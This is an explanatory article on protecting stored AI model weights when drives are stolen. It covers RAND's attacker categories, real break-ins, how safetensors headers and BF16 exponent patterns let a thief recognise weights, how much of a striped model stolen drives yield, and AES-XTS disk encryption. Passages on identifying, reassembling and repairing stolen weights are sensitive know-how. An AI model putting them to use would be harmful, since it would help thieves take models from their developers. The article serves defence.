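# Protecting stored AI model weights when drives are stolen

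## What is stored on the drives and who steals them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can have hundreds of billions of weights or more, which its developer stores as files on computer drives. Anyone with those files and suitable software can run the model, so a thief who takes an unencrypted drive may also get the model. Protecting stored weights means making sure that a thief can't use what is on the drive. Encryption provides most of this protection, but it fails if the thief gets the key along with the drive, or if someone left a forgotten unencrypted copy on another drive.

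### Weights and checkpoints

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and most of the weights are the multipliers. Training starts with more or less random weights and gradually adjusts them, using an enormous body of text, until the outputs are good. This is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND that introduced much of the subject's vocabulary, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

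A thief skips all of that. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers fit together, and the computing power to run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that this computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The architecture is a small obstacle because it is far more compact than the weights, many more employees have to know it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Common file formats also label each block of numbers with a name and its dimensions.

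*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares a stolen weight file with a stolen research idea. The idea helps only a thief who has the computers, data and engineers to train a model with it, while the weight file is usable at once. The new owner can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further for their own purposes. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on protecting weights, points out in the talk *Security* that fine-tuning can remove the safety behaviour the developer put in, and that the developer loses control over who uses the model and for what.

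A copy of the weights file works as well as the original because both contain the same bits. Recovering a stolen drive therefore does little to show that the weights are secure, since the thief may have copied them, and copying removes nothing from the drive.

The owner also cannot cancel stolen weights the way one cancels a stolen password. A password works only because some system checks it against a record, which the owner of that system can change. Stolen weights run on the thief's own machine, which the developer cannot reach, and training a better model does not disable the old one. RAND counts one known case, "and arguably two", of a leading model that leaked irreversibly: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, reported in early 2024. Both leaked as files passed around online, not on stolen drives, but the consequence is the same. Leaked weights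 lose value as newer models overtake them, but the developer cannot get them back. Any protection that keeps a stolen drive unreadable therefore has to be in place before the theft.

Developers store checkpoints as well as the finished weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, often with the extra data needed to resume from that point, so that developers don't lose weeks of work if a machine crashes. A long training run produces many checkpoints. A late one is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model, and the extra data would let the thief continue the training.

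### How large the files are

The size of a weight file is the number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the bytes each one takes. A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes, so the file size in terabytes of a model with one trillion parameters equals the number of bytes per parameter.

| What the file holds | Bytes per parameter | Size for one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits each | 2 | 2 TB |
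| Weights at 8 bits each | 1 | 1 TB |
| Weights at 4 bits each | 0.5 | 0.5 TB |
| Full training checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB |

The trillion-parameter figure is a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic. Developers of the strongest closed models mostly don't publish their parameter counts, though RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights are terabytes in size.

Developers make the 8-bit and 4-bit versions by rounding the weights, which makes the model cheaper to run but usually lowers its quality. In practice, a 4-bit file is slightly larger than the table shows because it also stores scaling factors for each group of weights. Rounding takes far less computing than training, so a thief with the 16-bit file can do it too. The smaller size matters to someone with little equipment. A server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerator chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, which is enough for the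 4-bit version but not the 8-bit one.

The checkpoint stores 14 bytes per weight, in three parts. Two bytes hold the 16-bit copy of the weight used for most calculations. Four more hold the same weight at full precision, because each training step changes a weight only slightly, and the usual 16-bit training format would round away a change of one part in a thousand. The remaining eight are for the optimiser, the procedure that decides how to change each weight. The most common type keeps two four-byte running averages per weight, one of its recent corrections and one of their squares. Some developers leave out the 16-bit copy, which they can recompute, or store the averages in fewer bits, so real checkpoints are often smaller. A thief who only wants to run the model can discard the averages and round the weights to 16 bits, which leaves 2 TB.

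The large size of frontier models (the most capable of their time) helps defend against theft over a network, but not against someone who steals the drive itself. RAND treats size as an advantage for the defender because it makes copying easier to notice and stop. Sending 2 TB over a network at one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, and somebody may be watching the traffic.

### The drives

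Data centres store files on three types of media, all of which keep their contents without power. Hard disks record data magnetically on spinning platters, and the larger data-centre models now hold 30 TB or more. Flash drives, also known as solid-state drives, keep data in memory chips behind a small controller. They are faster, so the weights that a server loads to answer users will usually be on flash. Common server models hold between 4 and 15 TB, and the largest exceed 120 TB. Magnetic tape is slow and cheap, and is used for backups and archives. A common LTO-9 cartridge holds 18 TB before compression. Tape is easy to overlook because a cartridge can lie for years on a shelf or in another company's vault.

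One 30 TB hard disk can hold fifteen copies of the 16-bit weights in the table, or two full checkpoints. One LTO-9 cartridge can hold a checkpoint with 4 TB to spare. A laptop with a 1 TB drive can hold the 4-bit version. Thiergart noted in 2025 that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, although she expected the weights to move into the data centres.

A drive's capacity gives only an upper limit on what a thief might find. Large storage systems commonly spread one file over several drives (striping), so a single drive from such a system may hold only scattered pieces of a model. Determining whether a stolen drive holds a whole model or pieces of one requires a record of how the system lays out its files.

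### Three kinds of theft

What a thief can read depends less on the type of drive than on what else leaves the building with it.

In the simplest case, the thief has only a drive, perhaps taken from a rack, a parcel or the trash. RAND lists discarded storage devices that nobody wiped or shredded as an easy, low-risk source. The thief connects the drive to another computer and reads any unencrypted data. If the owner encrypted the data and the key was never on that drive, the thief has only scrambled bits.

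A thief who takes a whole server that is switched off gets more than one who takes individual drives. The thief has all the server's drives, and therefore every part of a file striped across them. These include the system disk, which may hold configuration files, saved passwords or the key itself. The thief also gets any security chip on the main board. If the server normally restarts after a power cut and unlocks its drives without input from a person or another machine, it may also unlock them when the thief turns it on.

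Encrypting the drives gives little protection against an attacker with access to a running machine. A server that is using the weights normally has them decrypted in memory, often along with the key, and an intruder who gains control of it can read both without taking the drives. RAND describes how attackers posing as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London installed keyloggers, devices or programs that record what people type, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A keylogger can also capture the password to an encrypted drive the next time a legitimate user enters it. RAND concludes that encryption alone does not keep sensitive data from an attacker with physical access.

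If a server was running when thieves arrived, its encryption keys can still be exposed after it is switched off, because working memory takes a short time to lose its contents, and longer when it is cold. In a cold boot attack, the attacker freezes the memory (RAND describes using liquid nitrogen), restarts the computer with special software and reads what is left, including encryption keys. RAND groups this with attacks on tamper-resistant hardware, and thinks that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop the expertise for them. A burglar who unplugs the server and drives off is very unlikely to manage it.

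### Who the thieves are

RAND sorts hostile operations by their resources into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each of which includes the abilities of those below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions from 2024 unchanged. (RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match them number for number.)

| Category | People and time | Budget | What they start with |
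|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer means | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; the insider has significant access instead |
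| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, including specialists in physical operations, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

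The scale grew out of computer intrusions and fits burglary imperfectly. Breaking into a building can be cheap, and RAND notes that a capable adversary can anonymously hire local criminals to do it, at nearly no risk to itself if the location is easy to break into. The burglar may then belong in OC1 and the client in OC4, so a clumsy break-in is weak evidence of how skilled the drive's eventual holder is. Insiders also fit the scale imperfectly. RAND groups them with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, but a technician who replaces failed disks can steal one without a syndicate or a million dollars.

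The evidence behind the ratings is also weaker for physical access. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about digital attacks and the danger from insiders, but their views on physical access varied widely. The categories are useful for specifying which thief a given arrangement should withstand, but not for estimating how likely that thief is to make an attempt.

In all five cases, the thief may be after the hardware or the weights. Thieves who want the hardware get the data by accident. They either wipe the drives or sell them as they are, in which case a buyer might look and find the data. A thief who wants the weights finds out which drive holds them, may also go after the key, and would rather copy the drive and put it back than leave an empty slot. No theft of a frontier model's weights in this way appears to have become public. That is only weak evidence that none has happened,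 since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

Theft for the hardware itself is well documented. The thieves who hijacked data-centre shipments in 2026 were evidently after the hardware, which the theft-tracking firm Verisk CargoNet described to Fortune (2026) as "easily resold". An Nvidia server that costs roughly $550,000 in the United States sells for more than $1.1 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*.

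### The Chicago break-ins

In an early example, thieves struck a Chicago site four times in just over two years, in August and September 2005, in September 2006 and on 2 October 2007. C I Host, a Dallas web-hosting company, rented out space there for other firms' servers, on the third floor of a shared building. Miner (2007) reported in *Insecure Servers*, for the Chicago Reader, that the thieves took about 20 high-end servers in the last raid. One customer, James Ruffer, kept his machines in a locked cabinet that he did not hold the keys to. The thieves took two Dell servers and a router from it and left the cheaper servers in the same rack.

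The accounts disagree about how the thieves got in. In Miner's version, they sawed through a wall, and one of them Tasered an employee who came to check on the alarm. In ITBusiness.ca's *Data centre robbery a warning of what lies ahead*, the company's chief executive, Christopher Faulkner, said that two masked men climbed a fire escape and overpowered the only employee on the night shift. They used his badge and PIN at the door and forced him to provide the fingerprint the system also required. Faulkner said the hole in the wall came from a 2005 break-in, although Miner had seen plaster dust on the hallway carpet in November 2007. Estimates of the loss range from $15,000, reported in *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion* (Miller, 2007), to the $50,000 to $100,000 that Faulkner thought the equipment would cost new.

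There is less dispute about the thieves. The company's lawyer said that they "knew what they were doing", and Miner found police, customers and the company all leaning towards an inside job. An inside job is OC3 in RAND's scheme, at least on the insider's side. But the thieves' choice of machines suggests that they planned to resell them, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they were interested in the data.

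The thieves still got the data out of the building. Customers complained that the company blamed a faulty router for several days, so they had no reason during that time to ask what data someone else could now read. The locks, the badge reader and (if Faulkner is right) the fingerprint scanner had protected the room but could not protect a disk once it was outside. The thieves also took complete servers, including any keys stored on them for starting unattended.

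## Listing the drives and judging what a thief could read

After a theft like those in Chicago, the owner has to work out what was on the missing drives. This requires a list, made before the theft, of every drive that holds weights. The list should show which drives are unencrypted. Most of the reasons people give for thinking that a thief could not read an unencrypted drive are weak. The reasons given include an unusual file format and a file scattered over many drives.

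### Where the copies are

RAND describes how an attacker can avoid the main defences by finding a less well-protected copy of the data. Some of these copies are deliberate, such as backups or a research team's working copy, but the security team either doesn't know about them or hasn't invested in securing them. Others are left by accident, such as old checkpoints from training or a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete.

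| Where the copy is | What it usually holds | Why the list may omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Main storage | Finished weights and recent checkpoints | Failed and spare drives leave the system one at a time |
| Backups | Earlier states of main storage, on disk or tape | Another team or an outside company often runs them |
| Old checkpoints | Weights and training data for the optimiser from past runs | Nobody opens them after training ends |
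| Inference servers (which answer users) | The whole model, on local flash drives | Software makes the copy automatically, as a cache |
| Researchers' machines | Rounded or fine-tuned versions | Someone made them by hand for a short experiment |
| Cloud hosts | Any of the above | The provider chooses the physical drives |
| Outside evaluators | Weights for safety or performance tests | The copy outlives the test |
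| Customers | A working model on their own premises | The customer replaces and discards its own drives |

RAND names five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs independently. Checking each setting in turn is a sensible way to draft the list of drives. Drives that hold fine-tuned versions or versions with rounded weights belong on it too, because these versions keep nearly all of the original's value.

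Inference servers can account for most of the copies. If each server keeps the whole model on its own flash drives so that it can restart quickly, a service with 500 servers has 500 complete copies, and a thief needs the drives from only one server. Backups are a different problem because they preserve files that people have since deleted. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, which RAND says included backups of employees' workstation disks with passwords and keys in them. Such a backup would also contain any weights that were on the workstation when it was made.

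For each drive, the list needs the serial number, the location, the person responsible, the model or part of a model on it, and whether the data is encrypted and, if so, where the key is. A developer that rents cloud storage usually can't give a serial number, because the provider moves data between drives. The best it can do is list the account, the region and the provider's written terms on encryption and disposal.

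### The Heathrow memory stick

One of RAND's examples of a less secure copy is a USB stick that a London Heathrow employee dropped on the street in 2017. It held details of security patrols, the locations of surveillance cameras and plans for protecting the Queen. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later fined the airport. According to the ICO's *Heathrow Airport Limited fined £120,000 for serious failings*, the stick held 76 folders and over 1,000 files, with no encryption or password. A member of the public found it and viewed the files at a local library. The stick then went to a national newspaper, which copied the data before giving it back.

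The airport had rules against this, but the ICO found that staff widely broke them by using removable media, that the controls against copying data to unencrypted media were ineffective, and that only 2% of the 6,500 employees had received data protection training. A list of drives based on the airport's policies would have left out the stick, because the policies prohibited it. Weights could get out the same way, since a memory stick large enough for a 4-bit model fits in a pocket.

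### Signs of an incomplete list

A stranger discovered the missing entry at Heathrow, but a company can find such gaps itself by checking its list against other records. The number of drives it has bought should equal the total in service, kept as spares, returned to the maker and destroyed. If it bought 1,000 and can account for 988, twelve drives are missing from the list and may have left the building. The space in use on a storage system should also roughly match the total size of the files that the list places there. Backup logs show which machines the backup software copied, so a machine in the logs but not on the list is another gap.

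A list on which every drive complies with the rules is also suspicious, because researchers in a hurry make noncompliant copies and a thorough search would normally find a few.

Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, there may be several untracked copies of the weights on the internal network, but the developer must either prevent people from making copies that break the security rules or search for such copies regularly. By SL3, the weights are in a small number of centrally managed locations, and employees can't simply make another copy. Central storage protects better against the loss of a drive, because a network search reaches only machines that are switched on and connected, and so misses copies on a tape in a vault or a USB stick in a drawer.

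The next step is to judge what a thief could read from each unencrypted drive on the list. Deleting the files or damaging the drive doesn't guarantee protection, since specialists can often recover the data. The file format doesn't guarantee it either, as the most common format shows.

### What a standard weight file gives away

Many developers store weights in safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face. It is called safe because loading a file only reads in numbers, whereas loading a file in the older pickle format can run malicious code hidden inside it. Safetensors does not encrypt the weights, so anyone who can open the file can read them.

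Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes the file's three-part layout. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header follows in plain text and lists every tensor (an array of numbers, such as a table) with its name, its number type, its dimensions, and the positions where its data begins and ends. The rest of the file holds the numbers, with no gaps between tensors.

*Transposing tensor files*, on mmapped.blog, gives a small example with a tensor called "fc.weight", type F32 and shape [10, 784]. Anyone who opens the file in a program that displays raw bytes can read this entry. It describes a table of 10 rows and 784 columns of 32-bit numbers, which at four bytes each take up 10 × 784 × 4 = 31,360 bytes. The header of a large language model contains hundreds or thousands of these entries. Their names usually include the number of the layer (one of the stages that the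 text passes through in turn), and their dimensions show how wide each layer is, so a thief can get most of the architecture from the beginning of the file.

The thief also needs the tokeniser, the table that converts text into tokens and back, and some settings that can't be worked out from the dimensions. The header contains neither, but developers commonly keep both in small files in the same folder as the weights.

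The format also helps a thief who has only part of a file. The header gives each tensor's exact position, so software can load one tensor without reading the rest. Hugging Face designed this feature for splitting a model among several processors, and says it cut the time to load BLOOM, a large model, on eight processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds. A thief can use the same feature to extract every tensor that survived.

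### Private formats and missing software

A developer might instead store weights in a format of its own, without a readable header, and assume that nobody outside has the software to open it. But the numbers are recognisable without any labels. Current models mostly use a 16-bit format called BF16, which spends one bit on the sign of a number, eight on an exponent and seven on a fraction. The value is

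(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

The exponent gives the number's rough size, and the fraction gives the detail. A weight of 0.02, for example, is about 1.28 × 2^−6, so its exponent field contains 121. Most weights are small numbers of similar size, so the same few exponents recur often.

Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured how strong this pattern is. They used entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to record a value once one knows how often each value occurs:

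H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of weights with the value x. If all 256 possible exponents were equally common, the entropy would be eight bits. In the models Zhang and colleagues examined, it was about 2.6 bits, and only around 40 of the 256 exponents occurred at all. The sign (1 bit) and the fraction (7 bits) looked nearly random, so a 16-bit weight contains about 1 + 2.6 + 7 = 10.6 bits of information. Zhang and colleagues gave the common exponents shorter codes, which shrank a 405-billion-parameter Llama model from 812 GB to 551 GB without changing its outputs.

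Properly encrypted data doesn't shrink like this, because every value in it is equally common. *ZipServ* (2026) found that the seven most common exponents are consecutive and cover more than 95% of the weights in leading open models. In a BF16 file, every second byte contains the sign and the first seven bits of the exponent. Without the exponent's last bit, seven consecutive exponents leave only four patterns, or eight with the two signs. Eight of the 256 possible byte values would then make up over 95% of these bytes, compared with about 3% in encrypted data. A short program can check this on any fragment larger than a few kilobytes.

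If the test finds the pattern, the data is unencrypted. But data without the pattern may look random and still be readable, because compression also removes most of the pattern, and 4-bit weights don't have these exponents.

Recognising the weights is easier than running them, which requires working out where each tensor starts, what its dimensions are and how the tensors fit together. Most large language models are variations on the transformer, so the thief has a starting point. The thief can also test each guess by checking whether the model produces sensible text, since a wrong arrangement usually produces nonsense. The thief can skip this work after stealing a whole server, whose system disk probably contains the loading software, or with help from someone who used to work with the format.

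### Files spread over many drives

Striping is a better reason for doubting that a thief can read a model, because some of the data is missing from the stolen drives. How much is missing depends on how the storage system protects against drive failures.

Suppose a system cuts a 2 TB model into small blocks and puts three copies of each block on three different drives, chosen at random from 100. Each drive then holds 60 GB of the model, or 3%. A thief who steals ten drives might be expected to get 10% of the model, but the extra copies raise this considerably. The thief misses a block only if all three of its copies are on the 90 drives left behind, and the chance of that is

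90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 ≈ 0.73

The thief therefore gets about 27% of the blocks. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Drives stolen out of 100 | Share of the blocks | Amount of the 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.06 TB |
| 10 | 27% | 0.55 TB |
| 20 | 49% | 0.98 TB |
| 50 | 88% | 1.76 TB |
| 90 | 99.9% | just under 2 TB |

Thieves don't pick drives at random, and this can get them more of the data. Storage systems often keep the copies of a block in different racks, so that a fault in one rack can't destroy them all. If the 100 drives are in five racks of 20, each block has a copy in three of the five. Stealing one whole rack then yields 60% of the blocks, compared with 49% for 20 drives chosen at random, because no two drives in the rack hold the same block.

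Shares also add up over time. Someone who collects ten failed drives that an owner discarded over several years without wiping has as much as a burglar who took ten in one night, provided the drives held the same model.

Many large systems use an erasure code instead of full copies because it needs less space. In an "8+4" code, the system divides each stretch of data into eight pieces, calculates four more from them, and puts all twelve on different drives. Any eight pieces are enough to reconstruct the data, so the system can survive the loss of four drives. For the same reason, a thief with any eight of the twelve drives has the whole model, and one person can carry them out if all twelve are in one server.

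A thief with fewer than eight drives can still read part of the model. The usual kind of erasure code leaves the eight original pieces unchanged, so anyone can read them directly. If the system rotates the calculated pieces among the drives, as many do, each drive in a group of twelve holds a twelfth of the original data. One drive then gives the thief 8% of the model, four give 33%, seven give 58%, and eight give 100%. Erasure codes lack the protection of secret sharing, in which a thief with seven of the eight required pieces learns nothing.

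The thief also has to put the blocks in order, and the storage system's map of which block belongs where may be on a drive the thief didn't take. File headers may help. Developers usually save a large model as many separate files, each starting with a header that lists the tensors in that file and their lengths. If there are 400 files of 5 GB, a thief with ten of the 100 drives can expect to have the opening block of about 109 of them.

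### What part of a model is worth

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which researchers tried to run a model from only some of its drives. The closest evidence comes from attempts to shrink models by deleting whole layers and then training what is left to repair the damage.

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, the newest of these, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing the layers that seemed to matter least. Even so, the models kept at most 7% of their original score in mathematics and at most 5% in function calling (giving correct instructions to other software). A Llama model that lost two of its 16 layers kept 43% of its ability to follow instructions, and its average over six abilities fell to about 35% of the original level.

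Repair took little computing power and was fairly effective. After further training on a million tokens, the Llama model's average rose to about 83%, and Dhoka and colleagues did most of their work on this model with a laptop graphics processor. But they had an advantage that a thief would lack, because the intact model had written the answers they used for the repair, and the training examples covered the same skills as the tests. A thief could try to get similar answers by querying the developer's public service, a form of copying called distillation that RAND lists as a separate attack.

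*Scalpel and Brush* (2026) found that another small model tolerated even less loss. The model could do without one layer, about 3% of its parameters, but removing any two clearly worsened its answers on one type of problem. Larger models may tolerate more. The paper notes that earlier work removed more layers from them, although on different tasks and with different quality measures.

A thief usually can't choose which layers are missing from the stolen drives, and layers vary greatly in importance. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, removed layers one at a time from several models and measured the change in accuracy. Removing layer 16 from OLMo cut its accuracy by an average of 66% across ten sets of questions, while removing one layer from Mistral improved its results on a set of math problems.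 It is also hard to predict which layers matter. A common shortcut compares what goes into a layer with what comes out, and treats the layer as unimportant if the two are similar. Hinostroza and colleagues found that this shortcut gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, and was off by a wide margin in 53.6%.

More training doesn't necessarily repair heavy damage. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined a public version of Llama 3.1 that had lost half its layers and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens, with the original model as its teacher. The pruned model recovered only 49% of the original's score on school mathematics problems and 34% on short programming tasks. It can be compared only loosely with other pruned models, because its training data and the method used to select its layers were different. Few thieves could afford that much training,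 and they would not have the original model as a teacher.

The position of the missing layers also matters. Training runs often divide a model so that each machine holds a group of consecutive layers. If a machine is lost, the method in *All is Not Lost* (2025) fills in the missing group using the weights of the groups on either side, and training continues. The method fails for the first and last groups unless the developer accepts a significant setback. *Scalpel and Brush* similarly found that the first two layers of its model were indispensable.

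These results apply best to a drive from a single training machine, which may hold complete layers, and much less to striped storage. A thief with a random 27% of the striped blocks is missing nearly three-quarters of every layer, which is very unlikely to leave a working model. With 88% of the blocks, every layer still has gaps, and none of these studies tested that kind of damage. There is therefore no percentage below which one can call a partial copy harmless. A thief who lacks a couple of middle layers may need only a few days of training to get a useful model, while one with half the blocks scattered evenly may have very little of use.

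Even a fragment too small to run can reveal how the developer designed the model, especially if it includes a header. RAND's later report on algorithmic insights treats such design knowledge as a separate secret with its own five security levels.

### Whether obscurity counts

Private formats, missing software and scattered blocks without a map are all forms of obscurity. They protect the data only while the thief lacks some fact about how the owner stored it. Security specialists disagree about how much this protection should count.

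Keeping the format of the weights secret may delay a thief. Someone who steals servers to resell them will probably glance at the drives at most, and would have little reason to look further if they saw only unlabelled numbers. A determined thief would still have to spend time working out the format. Since weights lose value as newer models appear, a delay of some months would be worth having. Secrecy can also last a long time. The encryption for TETRA, a radio system that police forces use around the world, was secret, and its export version had a deliberate weakness that limited its keys to 32 bits. RAND says the weakness existed from 1995 but became public only in 2023.

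That example is weaker than it looks, because it only shows when the public found out. RAND also describes a powerful method of breaking ciphers that academics published in the late 1980s. IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew about it by then. The organisations most interested in stealing weights are also those most likely to solve a private format without telling anyone. In the TETRA case, secrecy also meant that the police forces relying on a 32-bit key had no way of knowing it was weak enough for an ordinary computer to try all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible values.

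There are two main reasons to count an obscure file format as no protection. First, every engineer who has written software to load the model knows the format, and people who have left the company may know it too. RAND advises developers who want to reach SL3 to assume that an attacker may be an insider or may have "spent more time researching the system than its developers". Second, a format is hard to replace once it leaks. The film industry's scrambling system for DVDs became permanently useless after someone accidentally exposed a decryption key, because the discs people already owned could not be changed. Similarly, the owner of a stolen drive cannot convert the files on it to a new format.

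Encryption also depends on a secret, but a key is a much better secret than a file format because it is short, only a few people or machines need it, and each drive can have a different one. The difficulty of guessing a key can also be calculated. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, far too many to try. No one can give a comparable figure for working out a file format, which might take a specialist an afternoon or a year, and a former employee ten minutes.

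An obscure format or layout should not count as protection when judging whether a thief could read a drive, but it can help decide which drives to encrypt first. A developer who has 200 unencrypted drives and can encrypt ten a day could reasonably start with the inference servers, which hold whole models in a standard format, and leave the drives with scattered blocks in a private format until last. The list should show those drives as readable until they are encrypted.

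## Encrypting the weights on the drives

Encryption turns the weights on a drive into data that looks random to anyone without the key. Most disk encryption uses a method called AES-XTS, including Windows (BitLocker), Apple's computers (FileVault), Linux (LUKS) and many self-encrypting drives, which encrypt data in their own controllers. AES is the cipher, a US government standard since 2001, and XTS is a way of applying it to a drive.

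### How AES-XTS works

AES uses a key to turn a 16-byte block of data into another 16 bytes, and anyone with the key can reverse the step. A block holds eight 16-bit weights. Drives store data in sectors, commonly 4,096 bytes long, and a sector of that size holds 256 blocks.

Using AES alone on each block would leave a pattern, because identical blocks would look identical after encryption. In a checkpoint from the very start of training, for example, the optimiser's running averages are all zero, and a thief would see an enormous run of repeated blocks. XTS prevents this by mixing the position of each block into the calculation. For block j of sector i, with both counts starting at zero, the computer first works out a number called the tweak:

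T = E_K2(i) × α^j

E_K2(i) is the sector number encrypted with AES under the key K2. α is a fixed element of a finite field, a number system in which every product fits into the same 128 bits. To multiply by α, the computer shifts the bits one place and, if a 1 falls off the end, flips four fixed bits. It therefore runs AES once to get the first tweak of a sector and finds the other 255 with little extra computation.

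It then encrypts the data P into the ciphertext C:

C = E_K1(P xor T) xor T

Xor compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Applying it twice with the same T restores the original bits, so someone with both keys can recover the data as P = D_K1(C xor T) xor T, where D is AES in reverse. During encryption, the first xor makes identical blocks different before they reach AES. The second stops an attacker from moving encrypted blocks around with predictable results. Without it, a block copied to a new position would decrypt to the original data xor the tweaks for the old and new positions.

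XTS uses separate keys, K1 for the data and K2 for the tweaks, to prevent an attack that would be possible if one key did both jobs. An attacker could write 16 zero bytes over the first encrypted block of sector i, and the computer would decrypt them to i xor T, where T is the block's tweak. Since the attacker knows i, they could work out T and then every other tweak in the sector. The attack only works if a computer decrypts data for the attacker, so it wouldn't help someone with a switched-off drive. XTS with two 128-bit keys counts as 128-bit encryption, although some products add the key lengths together and advertise 256 bits.

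### What a thief without the key gets

A thief who has one copy of a switched-off drive, but neither the key nor a way to get it, can't read any of the weights. The thief can see the drive's size and, with LUKS or BitLocker, a header that describes the encryption and usually contains the wrapped data key. Flash drives often report unused sectors as zeros, which shows roughly how much data there is. The encrypted sectors look random, and the test for the exponents of BF16 weights finds nothing in them.

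The thief could try every key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose the thief has a billion chips that each try a billion keys a second, which makes 10^18 guesses a second:

3.4 × 10^38 ÷ 10^18 = 3.4 × 10^20 seconds ≈ 10^13 years

On average, the search would find the key halfway through, after about 5 × 10^12 years, which is several hundred times the age of the universe. Finding a 256-bit key would take about 10^51 years. Cryptographers have looked for shortcuts since the 1990s, but the best published attack on full AES-128 reduces the work only by a factor of about four.

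These figures assume the key is random. If a password unlocks the drive and the wrapped data key is in the header, the thief will guess passwords instead. Eight random lower-case letters allow about 209 billion combinations. Encryption software deliberately makes each guess slow, but a thief who manages a million a second could try them all in 58 hours. Trying every combination of six words picked at random from a list of 7,776 would take about seven billion years at the same rate.

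### What AES-XTS does not protect against

XTS produces exactly as many bytes as it takes in, so an encrypted sector fits where the original was, with no room for a checksum that would reveal tampering. If an attacker alters a 16-byte block, it decrypts to random bytes that the attacker can't choose, and the computer reports no error. In a BF16 file, about half of the eight scrambled weights would be larger than 1 in magnitude, and some would be extremely large, so the developer would very likely notice that the model had stopped working. A subtler attack is to copy the drive, wait, and put some of the old blocks back in their old positions. These blocks decrypt correctly, so part of the model reverts to an earlier version. This matters when someone has had a drive for a while and then returned it. Detecting it requires a separate integrity check, such as a digital signature on the weight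 file.

XTS also lets someone with two copies of a drive's encrypted contents, made at different times, see which blocks have changed, because the same data in the same position under the same keys always gives the same ciphertext. This usually reveals little about weights. Ordinary training changes nearly all of them, so the comparison would show only that someone had saved a new checkpoint. After fine-tuning that altered a few layers, it could show where those layers are. A single stolen flash drive may hold both versions, since it writes new data to fresh memory cells and leaves the old data in place for a time. A laboratory that reads the chips directly may find both.

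Encryption does not protect a drive that is unlocked, even if the screen is locked. A self-encrypting drive normally stays unlocked until it loses power. Müller, Latzo and Freiling showed in 2012 that an attacker could sometimes keep such a drive powered, move its data cable to another computer and read everything on it. Pulling a drive out of a rack in the usual way cuts its power, which locks the drive.

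### Where to do the encrypting

The drive's controller, the operating system or the software that handles the files can do the encryption.

| Where | What it covers | Cost when loading weights | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive controller | Everything written to that drive | Almost none | No password set, or faulty firmware |
| Operating system | Every file on the volumes somebody chose to encrypt | Processor time, from negligible to severe | A volume left out, or the key stored on the system disk |
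| File or object | One file, including any copies of the encrypted version | Processor time, and sometimes an extra copy | Decrypted copies left behind |

A controller has its own AES circuit, which runs at the full speed of the drive, while an operating system has to use the server's processor. In *Speeding up Linux disk encryption* (2020), Korchagin, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, measured how encryption in Linux affects speed. He used a simulated disk in memory so that a slow drive couldn't distort the result. With a mix of reads and writes in 4 KB requests, encryption cut the speed from 1,126 MB per second to 147. AES accounted for only part of the loss. One processor core could encrypt about 1.8 GB per second, which Korchagin calculated should have left 696 MB per second. He blamed the rest of the loss on queues that held up each request inside Linux. Linux has had settings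 that skip these queues since version 5.9, released the same year.

Tom's Hardware ran a similar comparison on a Samsung flash drive under Windows in 2023. BitLocker's software encryption slowed the drive by up to 45%, depending on the task, while the drive's own encryption made little difference.

Encryption should slow model loading less than either test suggests, since software can read large files in much bigger requests. At 1.8 GB per second, one core needs about 18 minutes to decrypt 2 TB of weights. A flash drive that reads 7 GB per second delivers them in under five minutes, so keeping up with it would take four cores. A server with eight such drives would need about 31 cores. Recent processors are faster than the one Korchagin used. A server that loads a model once a week can probably tolerate a few extra minutes, but one that swaps models constantly may not be able to.

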